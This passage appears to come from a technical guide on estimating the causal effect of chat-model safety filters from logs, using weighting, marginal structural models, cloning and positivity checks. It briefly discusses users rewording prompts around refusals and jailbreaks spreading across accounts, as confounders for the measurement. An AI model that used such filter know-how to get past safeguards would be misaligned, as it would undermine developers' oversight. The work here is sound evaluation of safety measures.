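Randomness in the filter's own decision helps, for example if the developer lets a small random share of flagged answers through. Randomness elsewhere in the system may not help. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce one draft answer that the filter blocks and another that it passes. But the drafts that pass tend to be less harmful, so they can't represent the blocked ones.

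### When something other than the filter decides

A human reviewer may restrict an account because of details in a conversation that the score doesn't capture. If the restriction then blocks later answers whatever their score, the logged threshold no longer explains why they were blocked. Logging the restriction and its start date partly solves this, because analysts can then treat the restriction as another input to the blocking decision. But the reviewer's reasons may still predict harm, and restricted accounts may have no passed answers at all.

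A gradual rollout can help estimate a filter's effect if the developer gives the new version to a random subset of accounts, say 10%, because the two versions then provide the kind of variation that the data centers did. But if volunteers or large customers get it first, the comparison mixes the filter's effect with differences between customers. Settings that customers choose create the same problem. For example, customers who opt in to Claude Fable 5's fallback model may well run different products from those who keep the default block.

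In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study a similar problem, in which users choose which model to use. Someone who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its answers generously. Jin and Syrgkanis show that when such preferences go unrecorded, no amount of logged data is enough to determine which model is better. Replay (re-running the models on stored inputs) combined with a small experiment that assigns models at random is enough, although their proof covers only single exchanges.

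Updates can violate consistency because they change what the same log entry means. If the developer replaces the chat model in March, "passed" refers to the old model's answer before the change and the new model's answer after it. A filter update can also change the meaning of a score of 0.8. The analyst can treat each combination of versions separately, but each will have fewer conversations. An analyst who pools the combinations, or compares one version's months with another's, may mistake a change in what users were asking about for an effect of the filter.

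### Users who learn the filter

The log records how users react within a conversation, so the analysis can account for those reactions. But it only records how people behave under the current filter. If users learned that a developer had loosened the filter, they might word even their opening messages differently, and an analyst can't estimate that change by reweighting old conversations.

*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this with the example of a bank whose customers change their finances to qualify for a loan. Two customers who started in different positions may submit identical applications. A bank that has only the final applications can't tell the two apart, so it can't predict how each would respond to a different rule. The paper proposes that the bank keep its criteria private until a customer has applied,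 then suggest changes to those it rejects and record both versions of the application. From the changes customers make, the bank estimates how hard they find it to change, and uses that to predict which customers would submit which applications under a new rule.

The method assumes that people act independently and either choose from the suggested changes or change nothing. It also assumes that the way to measure the distance between two applications is known, and that people's sensitivity to that distance follows a log-normal distribution. Vo and colleagues tested the method on simulated behavior, partly using real credit records, and found that assuming the wrong cost parameters gave the wrong answer.

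For a filter, this means keeping the message a user wrote before any refusal separate from the rewordings that followed. The rest is harder to apply because there is no agreed measure of the effort needed to disguise a request. If someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past safeguards) on a forum, harm in one account can also depend on what the filter did in another, which statisticians call interference. Analyzing whole accounts handles users who open a new conversation after a refusal, but not interference between accounts. One warning sign would be a burst of nearly identical prompts across unrelated accounts soon after one such prompt worked.

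### Outcomes that never arrive

When a filter blocks an answer, nobody learns what the user would have done with it. Card payments have the same problem, because once a bank declines one, nobody finds out whether it was fraud. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026) works through an invented month with 1 million payments, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Banks decline 4,000 of the fraudulent payments. Of the 6,000 that go through, 2,000 are never reported and 1,500 are reported too late for the analysis. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 carry the wrong label, which leaves 2,300. Fraud therefore appears to make up about 0.24% of payments instead of 1%.

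Dhama's correction treats approval, reporting and timely arrival as a series of gates, each with its own propensity. In its simplest form, the estimated fraud rate is

$$\hat{\Psi}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{O_i\,\tilde{Y}_i}{e_i\,r_i\,p_i}$$

where $O_i$ is 1 if payment $i$ got through every gate and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{Y}_i$ is its recorded label. The propensities are $e_i$ for approval, $r_i$ for a report once approved, and $p_i$ for timely arrival once reported. If every fraudulent payment in the example had the average chance at each gate, the product would be $0.6 \times 0.667 \times 0.625 = 0.25$. Each fraud with a label would then count four times, and the 2,500 would stand for all 10,000. The full estimator also predicts the outcome at each gate, and in large samples it is correct if either the propensity or the prediction is right at every gate.

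The correction requires positivity and exchangeability at every gate. If a bank declines payments because of warning signs that aren't in the data, exchangeability fails and the correction underestimates fraud among declined payments. If a bank declines everything from one category of merchant, positivity fails and no estimator can recover that category's fraud rate from the data. Dhama gives proofs and worked examples but doesn't test the correction on real payments.

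In a chat log, the gates might be that the answer passed the filter, that someone learned what happened afterward, and that the grade arrived in time. Harm can also follow a blocked answer, as in the two-turn example, but it may be harder to detect if the user leaves. Agarwal and colleagues handled slow feedback by waiting a fixed time after every decision and recording a default value, such as zero, if nothing had arrived. A fixed wait also suits filters, since outcomes may become known faster after one action than after another. But a default of zero doesn't suit them, because silence after a refusal is poor evidence that someone is safe, whereas no click within ten minutes is decent evidence that a reader wasn't interested. If reviewers found only half of the harm in conversations filtered at both turns and counted the rest as safe, the harm rate for (1,1) would appear to be 3.25% instead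 of 6.5%.

### Wrong grades and deleted conversations

Automated graders make mistakes even when they have a complete transcript. Let $\varepsilon_{10}$ be the share of harmful outcomes that a grader misses and $\varepsilon_{01}$ the share of harmless ones it marks as harmful. Dhama replaces each recorded grade with

$$\tilde{Y}^{\text{corr}}=\frac{\tilde{Y}-\varepsilon_{01}}{1-\varepsilon_{10}-\varepsilon_{01}}$$

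which has the right average if the error rates are right. Suppose a grader misses 20% of harm and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. The true rates of 28% for never filtering and 6.5% for always filtering would then appear as 23.8% and 7.1%. The formula recovers the true rates, though its estimates have about 1.6 times the variance of the uncorrected ones.

The correction fails if the grader's error rates depend on the intervention but the analyst assumes they don't. If the grader misses half of all harm after refusals, because those transcripts look safe, the same formula gives 4.0% for always filtering. To avoid this, people need to check samples of both filtered and passed conversations so that the analyst can estimate separate error rates.

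Privacy rules can also make the missing conversations differ from the rest. Anthropic removes deleted chats in its commercial products from its back-end storage within 30 days. But if its safety classifiers flag a chat, in either its commercial or consumer products, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The filter may use a different classifier from the one that sets these flags, but the two are likely to overlap. If 1,000 of 10,000 conversations are flagged and users delete a fifth of each group, the log still keeps all the flagged ones, so their share rises from 10% to 12.2%. An analyst could correct for that with counts of the deleted conversations, but not for any tendency to delete the most sensitive ones. Once a flagged chat's text is gone, an analyst also can't give it a new outcome grade to match with its surviving safety score.

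The customers in a log can also change. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic's new retention policy for its Mythos-class models took effect. It applies to organizations that had arranged for zero data retention, so logs from before and after that date may cover different customers.

### How strong would an unrecorded cause have to be?

After all these checks, something unrecorded may still have influenced both the interventions and the harm. The E-value measures how strong it would have to be to explain away the whole estimated effect. For a single decision, the analyst divides the harm rate with the intervention by the rate without it, inverts the ratio if it is below 1, and calculates

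$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

where $RR$ is the resulting ratio. An unrecorded cause that is equally associated with the intervention and the outcome would need a risk ratio of at least $E$ with each.

*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (Sium, 2026) extends this to $T$ decisions by assuming that the biases at each decision multiply. If the biases are equally strong, $RR^{1/T}$ replaces $RR$ in the formula. In a simulation with two decisions, a risk ratio of 1.73 had an E-value of 2.85 if all the confounding occurred at one decision, but only 1.96 at each if both were equally confounded.

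In the two-turn example, the inverted ratio for always against never filtering is 28/6.5, or 4.31, which gives a single-decision E-value of 8.1. With confounding at both turns, the ratio per turn is $\sqrt{4.31}=2.08$, and the E-value falls to 3.6. If the same overall effect came from ten turns, the E-value would be 1.6. An analyst with real data should repeat the calculation using the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, which gives a lower E-value.

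Sium's multiplication rule is an assumption. The E-value covers only unrecorded causes, so a high E-value doesn't rule out problems from missing sequences or bad grades. The E-value also needs careful interpretation when machines make the decisions, because an override can be associated with the intervention far more strongly than with the outcome. If a cause has a risk ratio of $a$ with the intervention and $b$ with harm, the largest bias it can produce at one turn is $ab/(a+b-1)$. An unlogged account restriction that was nine times as common among filtered turns as among passed ones would need a risk ratio of only 2.4 with harm at each turn to explain away the effect. Developers restrict accounts because they expect harm from them, so an association that strong is quite possible.

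## Computing the weights and fitting the model

Once the log is ready, the analyst can turn the propensities into weights. In a conversation with $T$ turns, the filter made $T$ decisions, each with its own propensity given the history up to that point. The weight of conversation $i$ is the inverse of their product:

$$W_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{p_t(A_{it}\mid H_{it})}$$

To estimate the harm rate under one sequence, the analyst keeps the conversations that received it and takes the weighted average of their outcomes.

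In the two-turn example, the first propensity is always 0.5. A high-risk second message had a 0.1 chance of passing, so a high-risk conversation that was never filtered has a weight of $1/(0.5\times0.1)=20$. A low-risk second message had a 0.9 chance of passing, so the weight for a low-risk conversation that was never filtered is $1/(0.5\times0.9)=2.22$.

| Sequence | Second message | Conversations | Harmful | Weight | Weighted conversations | Weighted harmful |
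|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | High-risk | 3,000 | 1,200 | 20 | 60,000 | 24,000 |
| (0,0) | Low-risk | 18,000 | 1,800 | 2.22 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| (1,1) | High-risk | 13,500 | 1,350 | 2.22 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| (1,1) | Low-risk | 3,500 | 175 | 20 | 70,000 | 3,500 |

After weighting, 28% of (0,0) conversations end in harm (28,000 of 100,000), as do 6.5% of (1,1) conversations (6,500 of 100,000). Both rates match the g-formula. The weights also restore the mix of messages expected if the filter never fired. Of the (0,0) conversations, 60% are high-risk after weighting, compared with 14% before.

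### Why the weighted average is right

With two turns, the argument takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1=a_1,A_2=a_2\}\,Y}{p_1(a_1)\,p_2(a_2\mid a_1,L)}\right]
&=E\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_1=a_1\}}{p_1(a_1)}\,E[Y(a_1,a_2)\mid A_1=a_1,L]\right]\\
&=E[Y(a_1,a_2)\mid A_1=a_1]\\
&=E[Y(a_1,a_2)]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line handles the second turn. Consistency lets us write $Y(a_1,a_2)$ for $Y$. Among conversations with the same first action and the same $L$, a share $p_2$ received $a_2$. Sequential exchangeability makes that share representative of the group, so dividing by $p_2$ scales it up to represent the whole group. The second line does the same for the share $p_1$ that received $a_1$. The third uses exchangeability at the first turn, and positivity ensures that no step divides by zero.

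The average over $L$ in the second line covers whatever messages users sent after $a_1$. It does not hold the risk of the second message fixed, so the estimate keeps the first filter's benefit, which the regression adjustment removed. Shinozaki and Suzuki present weighting and the g-formula as two expressions for the same quantity. The g-formula requires knowing how users and outcomes respond, while weighting requires knowing only how the filter behaves, which is usually what a developer knows best.

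In a real log, the weights rarely add up to exactly the number of conversations. Suppose that, by chance, 3,100 high-risk messages instead of 3,000 had passed after an unfiltered first turn, with the same 40% harm rate. The weighted number of harmful conversations would then be 28,800. Dividing by 100,000 gives 28.8%, but dividing by the sum of the weights, which is now 102,000, gives 28.2%. Most analysts prefer the second estimate, which also can't exceed 100%.

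### Stabilized weights

Many published analyses replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of each action given only the earlier actions:

$$SW_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(A_{it}\mid A_{i1},\dots,A_{i,t-1})}{p_t(A_{it}\mid H_{it})}$$

In the example, half of first answers passed, and when the first answer passed, 42% of second answers did too. The numerator for (0,0) is therefore $0.5\times0.42=0.21$, and the two weights become 4.2 and 0.467. Summed over the unfiltered conversations, the weights now total 21,000, which is the actual number of those conversations.

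The estimate for (0,0) is still 28% because stabilizing multiplies the weight of every conversation with that sequence by the same 0.21, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights. Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* that stabilizing makes no difference when the MSM is saturated.

Stabilizing the weights does change the estimates when the MSM has fewer coefficients than there are sequences. The original weights give each of the four sequences a total weight of 100,000, however few conversations it had. Stabilized weights give each sequence a total equal to its actual count, so the fit relies more on the sequences that the log covers well. If the analyst leaves out the interaction term in the example, the original weights reproduce the earlier fit, with 26.1% for never filtering and 4.6% for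 always filtering. The stabilized weights give 25.9% and 3.9%. Both pairs are wrong because the model lacks the interaction term, and the weights only determine how the error is distributed across the sequences. In long conversations, where most sequences are rare, stabilizing the weights can make the estimates much more precise.

The numerator has to suit the MSM, though. Talbot, Atherton and colleagues, in *A cautionary note concerning the use of stabilized weights*, warn about MSMs that include only part of the treatment history. Suppose the analyst wants the effect of the second filter alone, leaving the first as it was in the log. The true effect is 16.25 points, but an MSM with only $a_2$, fitted with the stabilized weights above, gives 15.1. In the weighted data, 61% of the conversations not filtered at the second turn had been filtered at the first, compared with 37% of those filtered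 at the second, so the estimate includes part of the first filter's effect. Leaving the first action out of the numerator for the second turn fixes this.

Regimes cause a similar problem, and Shinozaki and Suzuki warn that stabilizing the weights is not always acceptable for them. Under the rule "pass the first answer, then filter high-risk messages only," some conversations have the sequence (0,1) and others (0,0). The two sequences have different numerators, which no longer cancel, so high-risk messages would make up 67% of the weighted conversations instead of 60%.

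### Recorded, re-run and fitted propensities

So far the propensities have been known exactly. This is the simplest case, in which a filter chooses at random with a set probability that the developer can record. Even then, a fitted propensity can be slightly better than the recorded one. In the log where 3,100 of 30,000 high-risk messages happened to pass, the observed rate is 10.33%. Using this rate instead of 10% lowers the weight from 20 to 19.35 and returns the estimate to exactly 28%. This works because the example has only two kinds of second message and thousands of each.

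Some filters are random even though nobody set a probability. For example, a language model that judges draft answers may give different verdicts on the same draft. If the developer kept the inputs and the filter version, the analyst can rerun the filter repeatedly on the stored draft and count how often the draft passes. The draft has to stay the same because a new one might deserve a different verdict.

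Estimating a small propensity takes many runs. If the true chance of passing is 0.1, then 20 runs have a 12% chance of producing no pass at all, which leaves the weight undefined. With 100 runs this almost never happens, but the average weight is still about 10% too high, because underestimating a propensity changes its inverse more than overestimating it does. The analyst can avoid this bias by running the filter until it repeats the logged action and using the number of runs as the weight. On average that number is exactly $1/p$, but it varies a lot, so it helps to repeat the procedure and average the results. If the filter gives the same verdict every time, it wasn't random for that input, and no weight can make up for the missing action.

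If neither of these is possible, the analyst has to fit a model that predicts the filter's action from the history, usually a logistic regression with one row per turn. A model that includes the right variables can still produce wrong weights. Shinozaki and Suzuki show this on their constructed dataset with a model that contains the only confounder but omits one interaction. Among people without the first exposure, the second exposure truly lowered the risk from 66% to 62%, but with the faulty weights it seemed to raise the risk from 62.5% to 63.9%. The only visible sign of the error was that two correct MSMs, which agreed under the right weights, now gave different answers.

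Errors again do the most damage when the propensity is small. Overestimating a propensity of 0.1 by two percentage points cuts the weight by a sixth, while the same error at 0.9 changes it by about 2%. A model can therefore look well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong for the conversations that matter most. Comparing predicted and actual frequencies separately for turns where the logged action was unlikely can reveal this. Errors also multiply over turns. If every fitted propensity is 5% too low, the weight of a ten-turn conversation is 67% too high.

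Using a more flexible model, such as one from machine learning, doesn't by itself solve the problem, because these models approach the truth more slowly as data accumulate (Pham, Baer and Ertefaie, 2024, *Nonparametric assessment of regimen response curve estimators*). Halving the error takes four times as much data with a correct logistic regression, but about eight times as much with the flexible method the paper studies. The leftover error in the propensities can dominate the estimate and make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. The paper proposes either tuning the flexible model specifically for weighting or adding a model of the outcome.

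Another difficulty is that some turns have no scores. In a two-stage filter like Anthropic's, the stronger classifier scores only the exchanges that the first stage flags. Kreif and colleagues had the same problem with blood tests, which diabetes patients took at irregular intervals. They carried the last result forward and included its age in the propensity model. Adding this information reduced the number of weights above 40 from 28 to 13, out of about 651,000. They argue that analysts don't need to guess the missing results as long as unseen results can't influence the treatment decision. That condition should hold for a filter, because it can't act on a score it never computed.

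### Copying conversations to compare thresholds

Suppose a message scored 0.3 and its answer passed, and the next message scored 0.7 and the filter fired. The rule "filter when the score exceeds $c$" would have made the same decisions for every $c$ from 0.3 up to but not including 0.7. Assigning the conversation to just one of those thresholds would discard most of the information it provides.

Epidemiologists handle this by cloning. The analyst makes a copy of the conversation for each threshold, say the nine from 0.1 to 0.9. Each copy stays in the analysis as long as the filter's logged actions match what its threshold would have produced. The copies for 0.1 and 0.2 drop out at the first turn, because those thresholds would have made the filter fire on the first message. The copies for 0.7 to 0.9 drop out at the second turn, because those thresholds would have let the second answer pass.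 The copies for 0.3 to 0.6 remain. Dropping a copy at its first mismatch is called artificial censoring, because the conversation itself continued.

The remaining copies are not representative, because whether a copy remains depends on the scores and on how the filter responded to them. To correct for this, the analyst weights each copy by the inverse of its probability of remaining. That probability is again the product of the propensities of the logged actions. If the first answer had a 0.5 chance of passing and the second a 0.9 chance of being filtered, all four copies have a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.22.

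Cloning also prevents survival time from biasing the comparison. *Estimating treatment duration effects via clone-censor-weight* (2026) compares two years of breast cancer treatment with five. During the first two years, everyone still on treatment is following both plans. Sorting patients by how long they eventually took the drug would put only people who had lived for five years in the five-year group, making long treatment look protective. Grouping conversations by how many times the filter fired would create the same bias, because a user who left after the second turn can't have been refused five times.

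Kreif and colleagues used this approach on records from 51,179 people with type 2 diabetes. They compared four rules for intensifying treatment, each triggered when a measure of long-term blood sugar reached 7, 7.5, 8 or 8.5%. The outcome was the onset or worsening of albuminuria, a sign of kidney damage. The unadjusted figures gave little evidence that the stricter rules helped, but with weighting, the estimated risk fell almost steadily as the threshold decreased.

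Ford, Robins and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Different CD4 Cell-Count Monitoring and Switching Strategies on Mortality*, studied when to switch people with HIV to second-line drugs, using data on 2,946 patients in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The data came from a trial in which all patients had regular CD4 tests, but doctors saw the results for only half of them. Patients with the same low count therefore often received different treatment for a reason unrelated to their health, which made the data unusually well suited to the method. The estimated chance of surviving a further 240 weeks was 96% if doctors tested patients every 12 weeks and switched those whose count fell below 100, compared with 92% with no CD4 tests.

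They also estimated the results of testing less often. To decide whether a patient had followed a rule with yearly tests, they used only the counts that yearly tests would have shown, but they calculated the weights from all the counts because all of them had influenced the doctors. A developer could use the same approach to estimate what would happen if an expensive classifier ran only on every third turn, provided that running it affects users only through any intervention that follows.

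Some regimes are partly random themselves. McGrath, Kawahara and colleagues (2025), in *Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies*, study rules that leave some decisions to the patient and doctor. If a new filter would take action $a$ with probability $g_t(a\mid H_t)$, that probability replaces the 1 in the numerator of the weight:

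$$W_i^{g}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g_t(A_{it}\mid H_{it})}{p_t(A_{it}\mid H_{it})}$$

For a fixed threshold, $g_t$ is 1 when the log matches the rule and 0 when it doesn't, so the method reduces to cloning and censoring.

Giving weight only to conversations that fully agree with the rule being evaluated wastes data. Under a rule with a threshold of 0.7, a conversation in which the filter fired at a score of 0.69 gets zero weight, although it is nearly what the rule would have produced. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) proposes giving such conversations partial weight, and choosing how closely they must match the rule by trading bias against variance. This seems reasonable for a score that is only a rough measure of risk. It makes less sense if users have learned to stay just below a known threshold, because conversations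 just below it then differ from those just above it.

### Fitting a curve over thresholds

The surviving copies go into a single dataset, with a column for the threshold each one represents. A weighted regression of harm on $c$ and $c^2$ then fits the quadratic MSM introduced earlier. Suppose that every message in the two-turn log also has a score between 0 and 1, and that the fit over thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 gives

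$$E[Y(g_c)]=0.07+0.02\,c+0.16\,c^2$$

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would then raise the harm rate from 18.8% to 21.8%.

A threshold of 1 means never filtering and a threshold of 0 means always filtering, so at those thresholds the curve should match the rates already estimated for the two sequences, 28% and 6.5%. It gives 25% and 7%. The gap at 1 suggests that harm rises too fast near that threshold for a quadratic to fit well, and this is the range that matters to a developer who wants to loosen the filter.

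A more general way to choose a curve, from Pham and colleagues, is to fit each candidate on part of the data and measure its squared error on the rest, averaged over thresholds. Analysts don't observe each conversation's outcome under every threshold, so the errors need the same weights as the outcomes. Ford and colleagues used a simpler method. They assumed that the effect of the CD4 threshold was linear on the scale of their model, then tried a flexible curve as a check.

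### Standard errors

Software that treats the weights as counts will analyze the 21,000 unfiltered conversations in the example as if there were 100,000. It will then give the 28% estimate a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The correct figure is about 0.56, because most of the estimate comes from 3,000 conversations that count 20 times each. A robust or "sandwich" formula, which uses the weights and the actual spread of the outcomes, gives this larger figure. The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 20.3 to 22.7 points for the difference between always and never filtering.

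That calculation assumes that conversations are independent, which they aren't if the same people come back. If each user contributes ten conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of a simple average is 1.9 times as large as it would be with independent conversations. Clustering the standard errors by user accounts for this correlation and for copies of the same conversation, which are not separate evidence.

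*Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025) reports that most implementations of the sandwich formula treat the weights as fixed, even when the propensities are fitted. This has tended to make intervals too wide for average effects over the whole population, and can make them too wide or too narrow for effects in a subgroup. In the two-turn example, the standard error barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.55, when the propensities come from the observed rates.

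The bootstrap accounts for all of this at once. The analyst draws users at random with replacement, keeping all of each user's conversations, then refits the propensity model, recalculates the weights and refits the MSM. Repeating this several hundred times (Ford and colleagues used 500) shows how much the estimate varies. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) notes that the bootstrap procedure is the same for any propensity model, whereas the sandwich formula has to change with the model. For risk ratios, which have skewed distributions, it recommends taking percentiles of the bootstrap estimates or working with logarithms.

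Refitting a large model hundreds of times may take too much compute. *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2025) examines a shortcut that calculates the weights once and resamples afterward. The argument for it relies on estimators that also include an outcome model, so the shortcut may not work with weights alone.

### Two analyses of real logs

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, the health-coaching study mentioned earlier, is one of the few to apply these weights to conversations between a language model and real users. It covers seven students, who rated 280 of the coach's answers. At each turn the coach could use a tool, such as web search, or not, and could answer concisely or in detail. The study compared four policies, including always and never using a tool. Its weights were ratios like $g_t/p_t$ above, with fitted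 propensities. It clipped the ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

Always using a tool scored 0.304 on the study's combined measure of satisfaction and technical success (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), against 0.044 for never using one (−0.045 to 0.198). However, users with low health literacy and high confidence did worse on both components when a tool was always used. The study divided only seven people into four groups, so at least one group had a single person. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they came from resampling the 23 sessions rather than the users.

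More important for safety interventions, the study multiplied the ratios for tool and style within each turn but did not multiply ratios across turns. It therefore estimates how a different choice would affect the rating of one answer, given the conversation up to that point. It leaves out any effect of earlier choices on what the user wrote later, which is why it includes a disclaimer about long-run effects. In the two-turn example, an analysis like this would miss the entire benefit of the first filter.

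*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) computes weights over whole histories in a study of security training at a university. The university sent its staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The logs cover 19,341 employees and 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. As with a safety filter, people received the intervention just after doing something risky, and past interventions may have changed their later behavior.

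Employees who clicked in one campaign had a 20% click rate in the next, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues fitted an MSM with stabilized weights to estimate how much of this gap the click and the training page caused. The denominator used each employee's earlier clicks and reports, the number of emails so far and the time since the last one. They capped the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles (0.164 and 1.775) and clustered the standard errors by employee. Their formula includes the earlier clicks in the numerator, but the numerator they fitted omits them. Omitting them was safer, given the warning from Talbot and colleagues, because the MSM here contains only the latest click.

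| Method | Estimated effect of a click and the training page on clicking next time |
|---|---|
| Regression without weights | +11.6 points |
| Weighting for recorded history | +9.8 points |
| Adjusting for stable differences between employees | +1.4 points |
| Both | +7.1 points |

Weighting alone changed little. The larger problem was that some employees are more likely to click than others, and a record of about ten emails per employee measures this only roughly. Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as plausible bounds on the true effect, but this holds only if the adjustment for stable differences between employees errs in the direction they expect. A developer who has logged all of a filter's inputs is in a better position.

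Everyone who clicked saw the training page and nobody else did, so the estimate is for the combined effect of the click and the page, and no weighting can separate them. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the page made people more careless. The study finds that the effect was smaller, 1.3 points instead of 6.2, after pages that used emotional framing or explained the mental shortcuts that phishing exploits. But each page belonged to one campaign, and the framing appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, so the email could account for some of the difference.

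## How estimates fail when a sequence is rare or absent

In the two-turn example, weighting gives the right harm rate for never filtering because the filter lets through one in ten high-risk second messages. Many real filters let far fewer through. The effect is easiest to see if we lower only that one-in-ten chance and keep the rest of the example the same.

At a chance of 0.1, the log of 100,000 conversations includes 3,000 in which both answers passed and the second message was high-risk. At 0.001, it includes about 30. Each has a weight of $1/(0.5\times0.001) = 2{,}000$, so together they still represent 60,000 conversations. If 12 of them ended in harm, the estimate is still 28%, but one more harmful ending would raise it by two percentage points, and the standard error is now about 7 points.

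At a probability of 0.00001, a log of this size contains 0.3 such conversations on average, and about three logs in four contain none. In those logs, the estimate comes entirely from low-risk messages and is 4%. If one high-risk message passes and the conversation ends in harm, its weight is 200,000 and the estimate jumps to 204%, which is impossible for a rate. Over many logs, the estimates still average 28%, the true rate, so the method is formally unbiased. But 89% of logs give about 4%, nearly all the others give about 204%, and none gives an estimate near 28%.

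At a chance of exactly zero, every log gives about 4%, however large it is.

These figures use raw weights, which are divided by the number of conversations in the log. Normalized weights, which are divided by their own sum, give estimates of 10% when the log has no high-risk example and 85% when it has a single harmful one.

### Structural gaps and near-violations

A structural gap is a history in which the logging policy could never take the action of interest. A near-violation is a history in which the action was possible but so unlikely that the log has few examples or none. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, calls these strict and near violations of positivity, and notes that both get less attention than confounding.

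More data helps with a near-violation but not with a structural gap. In a near-violation where the chance of passing is 0.001, a log 100 times as large gives about the same precision as the original example.

The developer often can't tell from the log whether a missing sequence is impossible or only rare. If 30,000 high-risk messages arrived and none passed the filter, the chance of passing could be zero, or it could be as high as about 1 in 10,000. The developer has to read the filter's rule to find out which.

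### How large the bias is

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, work out the bias from a structural gap for systems that make one decision at a time, such as a recommender choosing a product. Let $g(a\mid h)$ be the probability that the regime of interest takes action $a$ after history $h$, $p(a\mid h)$ the propensity in the log, and $m(h,a)$ the average outcome. The weighted estimate can include only actions that the logging policy could take, so on average it equals

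$$E\Big[\sum_{a:\,p(a\mid H)>0}p(a\mid H)\,\frac{g(a\mid H)}{p(a\mid H)}\,m(H,a)\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{a:\,p(a\mid H)>0}g(a\mid H)\,m(H,a)\Big]$$

The true value has the same terms but sums over all actions. Subtracting it leaves

$$\text{bias}=-E\Big[\sum_{a:\,p(a\mid H)=0}g(a\mid H)\,m(H,a)\Big]$$

The estimate treats every unsupported action as if its outcome were zero, and the formula doesn't include the size of the log.

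In the two-turn example, the gap is at the second turn, and the first-turn weights already give the right mix of second messages. If the filter never fired, 60% of conversations would reach the gap, and 40% of those would end in harm. The bias is therefore $-0.6\times0.4=-0.24$, so the estimate is 4% instead of the true 28%.

Because the outcome here is harm, zero is the best possible value, so a regime looks safer the more often it does something the log never recorded. Coding a safe ending as 1 would reverse the error, and the same log would give a safety rate of 36%, which implies 64% harm. An analyst who tries both codings and gets harm rates of 4% and 64% can tell that the log is missing some of what the regime does. Normalized weights give a harm rate of 10% under either coding, because that is the rate after low-risk second messages, the only ones left in the calculation.

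Either error would mislead a developer. The estimate for always filtering stays at 6.5% because the log has many examples of filtering. Compared with that, the raw estimate of 4% makes filtering seem to cause harm, and the normalized estimate of 10% makes it seem to prevent 3.5 percentage points of harm instead of 21.5.

The danger grows when a developer searches many candidate rules for the one with the best estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues define a rule's support divergence as how often, on average, it would take an action that the log can't contain. The rule of never filtering has a support divergence of 0.6. Their example amounts to comparing a good rule with a 10% harm rate and a bad rule with a 70% harm rate. If the bad rule takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and all of those end in harm, the estimate leaves out those harms and also comes to 10%, so no amount of data will separate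 the two rules. Capping the weights doesn't help either, because it reduces variance and this error is bias.

### Why the effective sample size can mislead

Analysts often summarize a set of weights by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of conversations that followed the sequence if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The table shows the effective sample size for never filtering, along with the normalized estimate and the standard error from the robust formula.

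| Chance that a high-risk message passes | High-risk examples | Estimated harm rate | Standard error, in points | Effective sample size | Mean raw weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 28% | 0.56 | 7,760 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 28% | 1.75 | 827 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 28% | 5.5 | 83 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.22 | 18,000 | 0.4 |

The effective sample size falls as high-risk examples become rare, which is a useful warning, but it jumps to its highest value when they disappear. This happens because the formula measures only how unequal the weights are among the conversations present, and the 18,000 that remain all have the same weight. The standard error also reflects only the conversations present, so it would give a confidence interval of 9.6% to 10.4% when the true rate is 28%.

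A low effective sample size is still a reason to distrust an estimate, especially when someone picks the highest-scoring of many rules. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used hospital records to evaluate computer-generated rules for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On their scale, 100 means that every patient survives, and the doctors' decisions scored 94.09. Rules with a small effective sample size scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample size rose. Luck could explain much of this. If a rule's score depended on ten equally weighted patients, each with a 94% chance of survival, the rule would score 100 more than half the time.

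Sun and Tang therefore discarded rules below a minimum effective sample size. They chose the minimums by hand, and acknowledge that no standard exists.

### Longer conversations

Suppose that each answer in a risky conversation has a 5% chance of passing unfiltered. Of a million three-turn conversations, only about 125 would be unfiltered at every turn, and each would have a weight of 8,000. If 28% of those ended in harm, the standard error of the estimated harm rate would be 4 percentage points. If the conversations had four turns, only about six would be unfiltered at every turn. Each additional turn multiplies the number of conversations needed to get 125 unfiltered ones by 20, so ten-turn conversations would require more than a quadrillion.

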